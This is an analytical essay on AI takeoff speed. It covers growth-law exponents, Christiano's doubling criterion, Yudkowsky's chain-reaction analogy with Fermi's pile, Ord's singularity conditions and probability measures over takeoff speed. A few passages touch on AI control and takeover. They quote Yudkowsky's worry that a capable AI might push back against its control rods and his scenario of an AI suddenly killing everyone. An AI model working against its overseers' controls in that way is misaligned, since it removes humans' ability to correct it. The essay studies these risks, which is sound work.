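Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output completes a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling. To apply this test to the power law, let A now stand for world output. The time to go from any level X to 2X is proportional to X^(1−p), so each doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before. That is half as long at p = 2 and a quarter as long at p = 3.

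Now take the first doubling that lasts one year. The doubling just before it lasted 2^(p−1) years. If that is four years or less, output at least doubled during the four years before the one-year doubling began, and the path passes. The condition is

2^(p−1) ≤ 4, so p ≤ 3

If p is above 3, the doubling before the one-year doubling took more than four years and all earlier ones took even longer, so the path fails. The ratio between successive doubling times is constant on a power-law path, so a path that passes Christiano's test of four years before one also passes his test of eight years before two. If p is 1 or less, doublings never get shorter, so an economy that now doubles every 25 years would never have a one-year doubling and the criterion would not apply.

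This result assumes that the four-year doubling must finish before the one-year doubling begins, which is how AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) applies the criterion. If the four-year interval only had to end before the one-year interval did, the two could overlap. Any continuously growing economy would then meet the criterion, however suddenly it took off, because the four-year interval could include almost all of the one-year doubling.

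At p = 3 the same curve is soft for Christiano and hard for Yudkowsky. Output doubles in four years, then in one year, then in three months, then in 23 days. The model reaches infinity four months after the one-year doubling ends, and output rises a thousandfold within those four months. The same rise takes just under a year at p = 2 and about two years and four months at p = 1.5. All three curves are soft by Christiano's criterion, which tests only the ratio of each doubling time to the previous one. For a power law, that ratio doesn't depend on the starting speed. Yudkowsky asks how long the rise takes, which depends on both the starting speed and the exponent.

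In *Hyperbolic growth*, Christiano lists how long past doublings of world output took. The one that ended in the year 1000 took 1,000 years, and later ones took 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years. He suggests that future doublings might take 20, 10, 5, 2, 1 and 0.5 years, though he has little idea when this acceleration will begin. These future doubling times roughly halve at each step, so p is about 2 and the path easily counts as slow. If the halving continued, output would become infinite about six months after the half-year doubling.

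### What economic history implies for the exponent

From the 1,000-year doubling to the 15-year one, each doubling took on average about 55 per cent as long as the one before, which gives a rough estimate of 1.9 for p. Formal fits give somewhat lower values. Johansen and Sornette's simplest fit to world population gives about 1.5, and Roodman, in a comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, estimates about 1.55 for world output since 10,000 BCE. All of these values are well below 3, so an economy that kept following its long-run pattern would have a slow takeoff by Christiano's criterion, even though all of these curves lead to a singularity.

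AI Impacts checked whether history had always met the criterion. By this test, the Industrial Revolution was a slow takeoff, but there were two apparent exceptions. World output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BCE, although it had never before doubled within 4,000 years. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BCE, with no earlier recorded doubling within 24,000 years. A power law would need an exponent above 3 to produce either exception. The second coincides with the beginning of agriculture, though records from that time are sparse.

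Recent figures, however, suggest slower than exponential growth. In Christiano's list, a doubling that took 15 years is followed by one that took 20, ending in 1995, which implies an exponent of about 0.6. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* likewise reports that the model may stop predicting hyperbolic growth if one estimates a key parameter from more recent data, and that the model probably exaggerates how much innovation drove growth before modern times. The estimate of p therefore depends on which centuries' data we use.

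World population shows why extending such curves is risky. Roodman recounts that in 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues fitted a hyperbola to world population and projected that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. They apparently meant the date as a joke, but the curve fitted the data they had. Population growth peaked at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half.

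Roodman's own model gives 2047 as the median year for world output to become infinite, with a 95 per cent range of 16 years either side. With his exponent of 1.55 and no random shocks, a singularity in 2047 requires a doubling time of about 11 years in 2019, his last data point. But world output had taken 19 years to double, and setting D = 19 in the formula moves the singularity to about 2069. The slower doubling fits Roodman's finding that growth since 1990 has been slower than the model predicts from earlier history. He doesn't expect infinite output, but he concludes that a system whose growth rate rises with its size is inherently unstable.

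### Output and capability

These exponents describe the world economy, and AI capability can follow a very different growth law. In the earlier example, AI output adds to human output. If AI output quadruples every year while human output stays constant at one unit, AI output grows exponentially, with p = 1, and rises a thousandfold in five years, which is soft by LessWrong's definition.

By Christiano's criterion, this takeoff is fast. The first one-year doubling begins when AI output is half a unit, and takes total output from 1.5 units to 3. Four years earlier, AI output was about 0.002 units and total output was about one, so total output grew by only half in those four years. In general, takeoff in an economy of this kind counts as slow only if AI output grows no faster than slightly under threefold a year, or a little faster if human output is also growing. *A slow takeoff might still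 look fast* gives threefold growth as the rough dividing line.

A five-year rise in AI output can therefore fail the criterion, and a hyperbola in which world output rises a thousandfold in four months can pass it. The total of human and AI output has no single exponent. Its growth rate starts at the slow rate of the human economy and moves towards that of AI, and this shift can be more abrupt than any change in AI's own growth.

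Yudkowsky rejects world output as the measure in his comments on Christiano's essay (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He expects the economy to keep growing at about 5 per cent a year until an AI suddenly kills everyone, with no period of 3,000 per cent growth first. He would count the AI consuming the solar system over a few days as the first one-year doubling, and he thinks no four-year doubling will come before it. He agrees that weaker AI systems will come first, but argues that a system with 95 per cent of the necessary technology may have much less than 10 per cent of the effect. His examples are the first nuclear reactor, which was just short of sustaining a chain reaction an hour before it succeeded, and the Wright brothers' earlier prototypes, which were not simply versions of the Flyer that flew 80 per cent slower.

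If he is right, world output could stay on its usual path while AI capability followed a power law with almost any exponent, so we could not estimate p from economic statistics. Christiano's criterion would correctly classify the takeoff as fast, but only after it had happened.

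## The multiplication factor and the time each round takes

The growth law dA/dt = c·A^p takes the rate constant c as given. Modeling self-improvement as a chain reaction suggests where c might come from. One improvement to an AI system makes further improvements of the same size possible. The average number of further improvements is k, the multiplication factor in Yudkowsky's 2013 report, and the time they take to arrive is the generation time T. In a nuclear reactor, k is the average number of neutrons from one splitting atom that split another.

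Yudkowsky introduced this comparison to the debate in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008), about a week before his keyhole claim. He called the analogy inexact because uranium atoms all split in much the same way, while a programmer can't make the same improvement to the same line of code twice. But he thought one could still ask about an AI's average k if improvements triggered more improvements regularly enough.

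### Chains that die out and chains that grow

Suppose k is 0.5. One improvement leads to half an improvement in the next round (on average), then a quarter, then an eighth, and the chain dies out. The total, counting the original improvement, is

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k)

which is 2 when k is 0.5.

The chain dies out, but progress continues as long as people keep doing research. If they make one improvement in every round, each improvement starts a new chain, and the overlapping chains bring progress to a steady speed of 1/(1 − k) times that of human work alone. Progress is then twice as fast at k = 0.5, ten times as fast at 0.9 and a hundred times as fast at 0.99. At k = 0.9, the speed takes about seven rounds to reach half its final value and 22 to reach nine tenths.

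At k = 1 every chain continues for ever at the same strength, so the speed of progress rises in a straight line as people start new chains. Above 1, a single chain grows without any help. After n rounds it produces k^n improvements per round, which doubles every ln 2 / ln k rounds. The doubling time is therefore

D = T × ln 2 / ln k

If each improvement adds the same amount to A, and k and T stay fixed, A grows exponentially, with p = 1 and c = ln k / T. For p to exceed 1, k has to rise or the rounds have to get shorter as capability increases.

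The table gives the values of k that produce growth at a human pace, assumed here to mean a doubling time of one to ten years.

| Length of a round | k for doubling every 10 years | k for doubling every year | Width of the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1.0002 | 1.002 | 0.002 |
| 1 week | 1.001 | 1.013 | 0.012 |
| 1 month | 1.006 | 1.06 | 0.05 |
| 6 months | 1.035 | 1.41 | 0.38 |
| 2 years | 1.15 | 4 | 2.85 |

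The range of k that produces a soft takeoff is narrow only if rounds are short by human standards. With one-day rounds, a k of 1.1 doubles the AI's output about every week, which is too fast for a soft takeoff. With six-month rounds, the same k gives a doubling time of 3.6 years, which is within the band. The earlier yardstick, a thousandfold rise in 2 to 20 years, allows faster doubling but gives the same contrast: k must be between about 1.001 and 1.01 for one-day rounds and between 1.19 and 5.6 for six-month rounds.

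These bands leave out the contribution of human researchers. Suppose that researchers without AI would take 20 years to make a certain amount of progress, and that they keep working at the same rate while AI multiplies each improvement. The time needed then depends on k as follows.

| k | One-day rounds | Six-month rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 years | 20 years |
| 0.5 | 10 years | 10.5 years |
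| 0.9 | 2 years | 4.9 years |
| 1 | 4 months | 4.2 years |
| 1.1 | 45 days | 3.8 years |
| 2 | 12 days | 2.3 years |

With one-day rounds, every k from 0 to 0.9 gives 2 to 20 years, and the whole human-paced range lies below 1, the region Yudkowsky labeled "fizzle" in 2013. With six-month rounds, the range runs from 0 to about 2.5. Yudkowsky could reply that k won't stay constant. If AI systems get better at research, k should rise, and with daily rounds a rise from 0.9 to 1.1 would take it out of the range. A wide range below 1 therefore produces a soft takeoff only if k stays there for years.

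The time also changes smoothly as k passes 1, just as it does when the growth exponent passes 1. In the daily column, k values of 0.9994 and 1.0006 give times only three days apart, at about four months each. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that there is "one hell of a big difference" between these two values, which is true if the process runs for thousands of rounds, because only the chain with the smaller k levels off.

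### How Fermi's pile stayed in a narrow band

Yudkowsky's example was the first self-sustaining nuclear reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team produced at the University of Chicago on 2 December 1942. The reactor was a pile of graphite and uranium, built in layers. Each layer raised k, because neutrons were more likely to hit another uranium atom before they escaped.

*Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (Fermi, 1952) describes how the team predicted the layer at which k would reach 1 before they built it. Uranium gives off a few neutrons spontaneously, and these fed the pile much as steady human work feeds an AI loop with k below 1. The neutron count at the centre rose from 42 a minute at the fifteenth layer to 12,400 at the fifty-fourth. Fermi divided the square of the pile's effective radius by this count and plotted the result, which fell steadily and was on course to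 reach zero, where k would be 1, at about the fifty-sixth layer. The builders had already put in strips of cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, and they stopped one layer beyond the critical point.

With all the cadmium rods out, k was about 1.0006 and the intensity doubled roughly every minute. Yudkowsky gives a doubling time of two minutes for the first run. His source may have confused the doubling time with the relaxation time, in which the intensity grows by a factor of about 2.7. Fermi puts the relaxation time at about two minutes. Alternatively, the last rod may still have been partly in during that run, which would have slowed the growth.

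At k = 1.0006, the intensity doubles in about 1,155 rounds, so with a doubling time of one minute, the average round lasted about a twentieth of a second. Most neutrons complete a round far faster. Yudkowsky explains in his 2013 report that most are "prompt" and come straight from the splitting atom, while about 0.6 per cent are "delayed" and come from the later breakdown of fission products. If all the neutrons had been prompt, a k of 1.0006 would have doubled the intensity every tenth of a second, so each round would have taken less than a ten-thousandth of a second. The delayed neutrons lengthened the average round about six hundredfold.

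They could do this only because the prompt neutrons alone had a k of 0.9946. The chain couldn't grow without the delayed neutrons, so it couldn't grow faster than they arrived. The Los Alamos report *Controlled Production of an Explosive Nuclear Chain Reaction* gives this dependence as the reason reactors are easy to control. Once prompt neutrons alone reach a k of 1, the delayed neutrons no longer limit the growth. The margin between that threshold and a k of 1 with delayed neutrons included is about 0.65 per cent, according to *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

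Fermi nevertheless found it "rather easy" to hold the pile at a constant level by hand. With one of the control strips a centimetre from its critical position, the relaxation time was about four hours. An operator pulled the last strip out, let the intensity climb for a few minutes, pushed the strip back to about the critical position and then occasionally moved it a centimetre or two, mostly to correct for changes in air pressure. If the intensity rose too far, safety rods dropped in automatically. The operators could keep k in this band because they could see its value and change it, whereas a random choice of k would almost never have landed there.

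This is a real objection to inferring that a small target will probably be missed, but it depends on two things AI developers may lack: a theory good enough to locate the threshold, and a process that doesn't interfere with its controls. The supplement attributes the pile's safety to Fermi's understanding and argues that nobody can model AI nearly as well. Yudkowsky points out that uranium bricks don't try to push a control rod back out, while a capable AI might work against its controls.

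He also says that he is not arguing by analogy, and the comments on his 2008 post show why he needed to say so. A commenter called Tyrrell suggested that Hanson was the Fermi of that debate, since he had a worked-out theory and a definite prediction. Another reader replied that Fermi had tested a precise mechanism, while Hanson was drawing a line through a few historical events, but added that Yudkowsky had no model that could produce numbers either.

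The delayed neutrons are more instructive than the rods, because AI research also has quick and slow steps. Suppose each improvement leads to 0.9 further improvements through software changes that take a day, and 0.2 through training runs that take six months. The growth rate g is the solution of

0.9·e^(−g·1 day) + 0.2·e^(−g·6 months) = 1

and the doubling time comes to just over six months, even though most of the improvements take a day. If the quick part rises to 1, the doubling time falls to about 48 days, and at 1.1 it is a week, whatever the slow part does. The human-paced band is about as wide as the slow steps' contribution to k. In a reactor that is well under 1 per cent, but in AI research it could be much larger.

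The AI in Yudkowsky's explosion scenario is "prompt critical", meaning that it can keep improving itself without waiting for new chip factories. The disagreement is therefore about whether the quick routes to improvement are enough by themselves, which an overall figure for k can't settle.

### Faster than exponential without a singularity

A chain with fixed k and T grows exponentially. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord asks what can make growth faster than that, and when it leads to a singularity. He starts from the general law dA/dt = f(A). The time to climb from one level to another is still the sum of many small steps, each taking dA / f(A), so the time to reach infinity is

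t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from the starting level A₀ to infinity

If this total is finite, the model has a singularity. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. He also requires f to stay above zero throughout, since growth would otherwise stop before reaching the singularity.

Under a power law, any growth that is faster than exponential meets the blow-up condition. Ord's counterexample is

dA/dt = A·log A

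Here the speed divided by A keeps increasing, so growth overtakes every exponential. But A does not become infinite in finite time, because the integral of dA / (A·log A) is log(log A), which rises without limit, though very slowly. The solution is A = A₀^(e^t), so log A grows exponentially and A squares at regular intervals. Starting from 2, A goes to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536. If each squaring takes a year, a thousandfold rise from 2 takes about three and a half years.

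Multiplying f by log(log A), and then by the logarithm of that, gives still faster laws with no singularity. Raising the last factor to any power above 1 brings the singularity back, so A·(log A)^1.01 has one. This leaves a thin zone of laws between exponential growth and growth with a singularity. Ord thinks f = A·log A is plausible if A counts AI researchers who each pick up a little from the others' work, so that each contributes in proportion to the logarithm of their number. Ord later found that the futurist Ray Kurzweil had already preferred this law for the same reason. Ord accepts that duplicated effort, or ideas that get harder to find, could easily push growth out of the zone.

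The blow-up condition depends on how f behaves all the way to infinity. Ord concludes that nobody can confirm or rule out a singularity by measuring returns over a limited range, because a shortfall at one level can be made up at a higher one. However, the time a thousandfold rise takes depends only on f between the starting level and a thousand times that level. Measurements over a limited range could therefore still provide a good deal of evidence about whether takeoff is soft.

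### Rounds of fixed length

Differential equations assume that every gain feeds back at once. Ord replaces them with rounds, so that each system builds the next:

A(n+1) = A(n) + f(A(n))

If every round takes the same time, there can be no singularity, however fast f grows. Only finitely many rounds fit before any given date, and each adds a finite amount. The same is true if rounds get shorter but never fall below some minimum length.

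If f(A) = A² and A starts at 1, the continuous law reaches infinity after one unit of time. In rounds that last one unit each, A goes 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, so it has only doubled by the time the continuous version is infinite. It passes a thousand in the fourth round, after four years if each round takes a year or four days if each takes a day. Ord calls growth of this kind the default for feedback loops. It has no singularity, but that doesn't determine whether takeoff is hard or soft.

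Two months after Ord's paper, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, proved a similar result for a model in which AI research labour depends on how capable AI was some time ago, as it would if each improvement had to be deployed before it could help. With no delay, the model has a singularity whenever r is above 1, where r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Any fixed delay, however short, removes the singularity. The logarithm of A still grows exponentially, by a factor of r per delay period. With a three-month delay and r = 1.386, the logarithm eventually doubles about every 6.37 months.

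A three-month delay can move a thousandfold rise from outside the 2-to-20-year band to inside it. As an illustration, Li and colleagues use a starting growth rate equivalent to doubling every 4.5 months. Without a delay, their model passes a thousandfold rise after 15.5 months and becomes infinite just over a month later. Solving the delayed equation step by step for a three-month delay, with A constant before the start, gives about 33 months for the same rise. The last tenfold gain takes more than six months instead of about seven weeks.

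Li and colleagues' proof covers only models in which all feedback is delayed. They say it doesn't apply if there is also an instant feedback channel. This exception corresponds to a reactor that can run on prompt neutrons.

In another version of the model, improvements arrive at random moments and without a delay. Average growth is the same, but the date of the singularity varies, and the spread depends on the size of each improvement. If improvements are 1 per cent each, nine in ten simulated histories end between 15.5 and 17.9 months. If each one doubles capability, the range is 9.7 to 31.9 months, and if each multiplies it by ten, 6.9 to 57 months. A process made of a few large breakthroughs could therefore produce a soft or a hard takeoff by luck, with the same law and the same parameters. As the date approached, even an observer who knew the parameters could not predict the remaining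 time any more precisely, relative to its length.

In another of their models, AI developers can turn the singularity into plain exponential growth by diverting a growing share of their automated researchers to other work, such as safety. This works something like a control rod. With the illustrative values, the diverted share must be 47 per cent when AI is ten times as capable as at the start and 85 per cent when it is a thousand times as capable. A constant share only postpones the singularity. Developers in a race would have to give up more and more of their own speed, a much greater sacrifice than Fermi's strip of cadmium required.

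### Rounds that get shorter

A singularity is possible again if the rounds shrink towards zero. Ord's Singularity Theorem gives the exact requirement. Let T(n) be the length of the nth round. There is a singularity if and only if

- the round lengths T(1) + T(2) + T(3) + … add up to a finite time, and
- the gains in A from all the rounds add up to infinity.

Ord calls the requirement on time the Zeno condition, after the philosopher whose paradoxes involve infinitely many steps. He calls the requirement on gains the boundlessness condition. Both must hold, and meeting one by a wide margin does not make up for failing the other.

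He illustrates this with two loops. In one, the nth round takes 1/n units of time and multiplies A by 2^A. In the other, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 units and adds 1/n to A. The round lengths of the fast-growing loop add up to infinity, so it has no singularity, while the slow-growing loop has one.

But if both loops start at A = 1, the one with a singularity has the softer takeoff. The loop without a singularity grows to 2, 8 and then 2,048, passing a thousand in less than two units of time. The loop with a singularity needs about 100 units to get that far, which is almost all the time it has before the model breaks down. If the unit is a month, that is under two months against more than eight years.

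The idea of shrinking rounds goes back to a 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, which Ord describes. In the model, AI systems do the research that doubles the speed of computers, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before, as it did for Yudkowsky's chip engineers. If the first doubling takes two years, the singularity comes after four years.

The roboticist Hans Moravec showed that infinitely many rounds can fit into a finite time even if computer speed grows more slowly than exponentially. If the nth generation of machines is n² times as fast as the first, the rounds last 1, 1/4, 1/9, … times as long as the first one, and the total is about 1.64 times its length. If the nth generation is only n times as fast, the rounds last 1, 1/2, 1/3, … times as long, and the total grows without limit. The boundary between the two cases is a speed-up of n·log n·log(log n)…,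 which has the same chain of logarithms as the boundary between growth laws with and without a singularity.

Suppose the first generation takes two years to design its successor. With linear speed-ups, machines a thousand times as fast as the first arrive after about 15 years. They take a little over three years with quadratic speed-ups and four in Solomonoff's version. All three times fall in the 2-to-20-year band, and the quadratic version and Solomonoff's both end in a singularity.

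Ord doubts that real rounds can keep shrinking forever. Solomonoff's model leaves out the growing amounts of labour and capital that Moore's Law has needed, and the time it takes to build a factory for a new kind of chip. AI systems might also shorten the time it takes to train their successors, but Ord expects training time to reach a minimum too. An AI can already redesign its scaffold (the software that feeds it tasks and tools) in seconds, but he expects the gains to run out quickly if the model itself doesn't change. Developing better methods for the main training run takes months, and replacing the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades.

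### From human speed to machine speed

If the generation time has a floor and each round improves A by a constant proportion, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes growth in four phases. At first, human researchers drive exponential growth. As AI takes over more of the work, rounds get shorter and growth is faster than exponential. Once rounds can't get any shorter, growth is exponential again, but at machine speed. Finally, A levels off as it approaches a ceiling, such as the limit set by the available hardware or training data. If each round instead adds a constant amount to A, growth in the third phase is linear.

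On this path, growth is faster than exponential only while the work is passing from people to machines. Suppose each fully automated round raises capability by 10 per cent (k = 1.1). A thousandfold rise then takes about 72 rounds, or 2 to 20 years if each round lasts between about 10 and 100 days. With one-day rounds the rise takes ten weeks, and with six-month rounds it takes 36 years. Loops built around months-long training runs would take close to 20 years or longer, while loops that only change software could take much less than two years.

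The handover itself could also take up much of the time. Ord gives the example of a measure of capability that grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third. If this pattern continued, there would be no singularity, but capability would rise a thousandfold in about a year. Ord doesn't claim that ruling out a singularity makes recursive self-improvement manageable. He notes that even if AI only made research ten times as fast, without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring as much progress as humans alone would make in a decade.

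## What it means for a range of parameter values to be small

Under the growth equation dA/dt = c·A^p, if capability A starts out doubling once a year, exponents p from 0.82 to 1.72 give a thousandfold rise in 2 to 20 years. Whether that range is small depends on how probable the exponents outside it are, which the equation doesn't specify. Anyone who calls soft takeoff a small target is assuming a probability measure, which is a rule for dividing a total probability of one among the possible growth laws. Yudkowsky's 2008 post on hard takeoff doesn't give one, and the several available measures lead to very different answers.

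### Exact values and bands

Suppose our beliefs about p follow a bell curve centred on 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The chance that p lies within 0.01 of 1 is about 1.6 per cent, the chance that it lies within 0.001 is a tenth of that, and the chance that it equals 1 exactly is zero. Under any smooth distribution, the chance that p equals 1.3 or any other single number is also zero. But the chance that p lies between 0.82 and 1.72 is 57 per cent. If we instead spread p evenly from 0 to 3, the chance that it equals 1 exactly is still zero, and the chance that it lies between 0.82 and 1.72 is 30 per cent.

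The economist Jakub Growiec (2010), in *Knife-edge conditions in the modeling of long-run growth regularities*, calls a condition a knife edge if the values that satisfy it form a set with an "empty interior". This means that every permitted value has forbidden values as close to it as you like. Exponential growth that lasts forever is a knife edge because it requires p to be exactly 1. Human-paced growth isn't, because p = 1.2, for example, is permitted and so are all values close enough to it.

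The probability of zero also depends on the distribution being smooth. Someone with a reason to expect exactly proportional growth, for instance because twice as many copies of an AI do exactly twice as much work, would give p = 1 a positive probability. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord makes a similar point about A·log A, the law that outgrows every exponential without reaching a singularity. Among power laws with a randomly chosen exponent, it looks like "the edge of the edge of the knife". If we don't know the form of the law and give A·log A some chance of being right, the target grows. He thinks the target looked small mainly because a power law was assumed.

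### The economists' quarrel over exact values

Growth economists have argued for decades about models that need a parameter to take an exact value. Income per person in rich countries has grown at a very steady rate, and models in which investment or research drives that growth usually need some quantity to obey the power law with p equal to 1. Robert Solow complained in 1994 that you would have to "believe in the tooth fairy" to expect returns to capital to be exactly constant. Charles Jones developed this into the linearity critique, which holds that there is no prior reason for the exponent to be exactly 1, whichever quantity a modeller puts into the equation.

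Jones's own solution was to move the exact value to population growth, where it is more believable. In his model (the next section covers its treatment of research), lasting growth in living standards comes from population growth, and he argued that people naturally reproduce in proportion to their number. Solow doubted this too, because he thought that birth rates probably depend on population size and that environmental and social limits bend population curves into an S.

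Dalgaard and Kreiner (2003), in *Endogenous Growth*, reply that the critics have mistaken a convenient formula for a requirement. They show that steady growth requires only that the growth rate settle towards some positive number as knowledge accumulates, not that returns be constant at every level of knowledge. For example, if the level of knowledge, A, grows each year by 5 per cent plus 20 per cent divided by √A, growth slows from 25 per cent at A = 1 to 7 per cent at A = 100, and never falls below 5 per cent. Returns diminish the whole way. The local exponent (the value of p that fits best around a given level) still rises from 0.6 at A = 1 to 0.86 at A = 100 and then towards 1, although the example doesn't assume an exponent of 1.

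This makes exponential growth much less of a fluke, but Dalgaard and Kreiner get their result after excluding explosive growth. The growth rate then either settles above zero or falls to zero, and neither outcome requires finely tuned parameters. The exclusion is a bigger weakness for AI than for national economies, because the dispute over takeoff is about whether growth will explode.

Growiec's 2007 paper *Beyond the linearity critique* showed that every model that produces exponential growth contains a knife-edge assumption. In 2010 he extended this result to any sufficiently smooth growth pattern that a modeller fixes in advance. His proof adds a tiny constant to an equation that produces the pattern and shows that the old path no longer solves the new equation. An S-shaped logistic curve therefore depends on a knife-edge assumption just as an exponential does.

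It is unfair to compare exponential growth, which is one pattern, with "stall" and "explode", which are regions containing many patterns, because any single pattern would look extremely unlikely. A fair comparison would use the region containing every growth law that gives a human-paced rise.

Growiec also proves that a tiny extra term can change the long-run behaviour of any model of unlimited growth. If the term is positive, the model reaches infinity at a finite date, and if it is negative, the model stays below a ceiling. Suppose an AI's capability doubles every year, and we add to its growth equation a term proportional to the square of capability that initially contributes one part in a million. Capability then becomes infinite after about 20 years, or levels off at a million times its starting value if the term is negative. Either way, the time capability takes to rise a thousandfold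 changes by only about half a day. Growiec accepts that changes in long-run behaviour may not harm a model if they take long enough to appear, and he leaves open whether that will be "in 5 or in 555 years". He suggests that one reasonable response is to study only finite periods, an approach he associates with the economist Jonathan Temple.

A finite period isn't a complete defence because, as Growiec points out, a steeper extra term can bring the breakdown as close as one likes. If the one-in-a-million term grows as A²¹ instead of A², capability becomes infinite after a year. Nobody proposes a law in which one doubling of capability makes part of the research two million times as fast, but ruling it out requires judgment about AI research as well as the mathematics of knife edges.

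All these examples also assume that one law holds throughout the rise. A more realistic measure would let the returns vary from stage to stage. With a constant exponent of 1.5, the doubling time shrinks 32-fold over ten doublings. If each doubling instead has its own exponent, unrelated to the others and typically 0.5 above or below 1, easy and hard stretches partly cancel, and the doubling time typically changes only threefold over ten doublings. If returns to research vary in this way, human-paced growth is more likely than a single draw of p suggests, but this doesn't hold if whatever makes research easy or hard persists throughout.

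### Spreading probability over timescales

Yudkowsky's argument was mainly about time, but in the 2008 reply that *Narrow window argument against continuous takeoff* reproduces, he put the outcome of AI development in a "(much larger) not-human space". To check this, we need a way to compare the sizes of the human and not-human spaces.

A natural choice is to give equal probability to each factor of ten in the doubling time, which is called a log-uniform distribution. Suppose the doubling time could be anything from a millisecond to ten billion years, a range of about 20.5 factors of ten. Human-paced doubling times, from a month to 30 years, cover about 2.6 of those factors, so their probability is about one in eight. Faster doubling times have a probability of 46 per cent, and slower ones 42 per cent.

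A one-in-eight chance is low but not astonishing. Yudkowsky could also exclude the slow side, because he argued that slow projects lose to faster ones, and this would raise the human-paced share of the remaining range to about one in five. But the result depends almost entirely on where the range begins and ends.

| Range of possible doubling times | Under a month | A month to 30 years | Over 30 years |
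|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest meaningful time in physics to the age of the universe | 82% | 4% | 14% |
| A millisecond to ten billion years | 46% | 12% | 42% |
| A day to a thousand years | 27% | 46% | 27% |
| A week to a century | 17% | 69% | 14% |

The chance of soft takeoff can therefore be 4 per cent or 69 per cent, depending on which extremes a person takes seriously. Removing the limits of the range altogether doesn't help, because equal shares for infinitely many factors of ten can't add up to one. As the range widens, the human-paced share falls towards zero, but so does the share of any other finite interval, including one that would suit beings who lived for a million years.

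Such measures rest on the principle of indifference, which is the rule that we should treat possibilities as equally likely when we have no reason to favour one. Philosophers have known at least since Joseph Bertrand's puzzles of 1889 that the resulting probabilities can depend on how we describe the possibilities. If we spread probability evenly over the doubling time, from a millisecond to ten billion years, nine tenths of it falls on doubling times of more than a billion years. If we spread it evenly over the number of doublings per year, 99.9 per cent falls on doubling times of less than a second. Both distributions express ignorance about the same process, and both give human-paced growth a chance of less than one in a hundred million.

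The log-uniform distribution has the advantage of giving the same answer for doubling times and for their reciprocals. It is probably the best available measure for someone who knows nothing about AI research except the two ends of the range. But people who argue about takeoff know more than that, and a measure that gives a doubling every few milliseconds the same weight as one every few years ignores most of what they know.

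### The unit of capability

Measures over time at least don't depend on the unit in which we count capability. Measures over the growth exponent do. Let B = A^q be a second unit for the same capability, with q positive. If q is 2, for instance, a system that scores twice as high in A scores four times as high in B. Differentiating B and substituting the power law for dA/dt gives

dB/dt = q·A^(q−1)·c·A^p = q·c·A^(p+q−1)

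and because A = B^(1/q), this is

dB/dt = q·c·B^(1 + (p−1)/q)

Capability still follows a power law, but its exponent is now 1 + (p−1)/q, so the exponent's distance from 1 has been divided by q. The AI's history is unchanged, and every event in it happens on the same date as before.

The next table expresses the exponent band from 0.82 to 1.72 in two other units. For each unit, it spreads values evenly over the range that corresponds to exponents from 0 to 3.

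| Unit | Human-timescale band | Width | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| √A | 0.64 to 2.44 | 1.80 | 60% |
| A | 0.82 to 1.72 | 0.90 | 30% |
| A² | 0.91 to 1.36 | 0.45 | 15% |

The three rows describe the same set of histories, in which A takes between 2 and 20 years to go from 1 to 1,000, but the probability varies fourfold. Calling the band for p narrow therefore means little without a unit and a reason to spread probability evenly in that unit. The threshold at 1 does not depend on the unit, because (p−1)/q always has the same sign as p−1. An exponent above 1 in one of these units is above 1 in all of them, and the model reaches infinity on the same date in each.

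Taking a logarithm is a more drastic change of unit. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord gives the example of chess, where researchers usually measure programs by their Elo rating. The rating is based on a model in which each player has a strength, and the odds that one player beats another are the ratio of their strengths. The Elo rating is the logarithm of strength, adjusted to resemble an older scale. A rise of 400 points multiplies the odds by ten, so a program that gains 50 points every year improves linearly in rating but exponentially in strength, which grows by about a third each year. Ord isn't sure which description is better, and sees the same problem in overall measures of AI progress.

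Taking logarithms preserves a singularity, because if a quantity passes every finite level by some date, so does its logarithm. Ord calls two measures "similar" when unbounded growth in either one implies unbounded growth in the other. If one of two similar measures has a singularity, so does the other, but one can grow faster than exponentially while the other does not.

When two measures aren't similar to each other, even a singularity can be an effect of the unit. Ord's example is the average time between a system's failures. Suppose an AI makes a mistake on 10 per cent of its tasks, and this falls by one percentage point every month. The AI goes 10 tasks between failures at the start, 20 after five months and 100 after nine, and after ten the number becomes infinite. In the notation used here, the interval between failures follows the power law with p = 2, the same hyperbola as the savings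 account whose interest rate rises with its balance. Yet the AI has only become completely reliable at one kind of task, in equal steps. Ord compares this with the singularity at the edge of a black hole in Karl Schwarzschild's equations of 1916, which physicists took decades to recognise as a product of his coordinates.

Growiec's paper contains a similar example from economics. If a quantity x follows a logistic curve up to a ceiling, then x divided by its distance from the ceiling can grow exponentially forever. So if the share of tasks that an AI completes correctly follows a logistic curve towards 100 per cent, its odds of success grow exponentially for as long as the curve holds.

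Ord applies the warning to a popular measure of AI progress, the time horizon published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that an AI completes about half the time. Ord thinks it is somewhat like a time between failures. An AI with an infinite time horizon could do the kinds of tasks in the test at any length with perfect reliability, but it might still learn slowly from new examples or lack creativity. It also needn't be any faster, so an infinite horizon is unlikely to shorten the rounds of self-improvement. Ord has a related doubt about "effective compute", which combines the amount of computing power with the efficiency of the software. Even an unlimited amount of it might not make today's kinds of AI good at tasks whose answers can't be scored automatically.

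Defining the band by events avoids much of this trouble. The time between the first AI that matches the best human research group and the first AI that does a year of that group's work in a day stays the same if we measure capability on a different scale, such as its square root. People can still disagree about when those events have happened.

### Starting from a human pace

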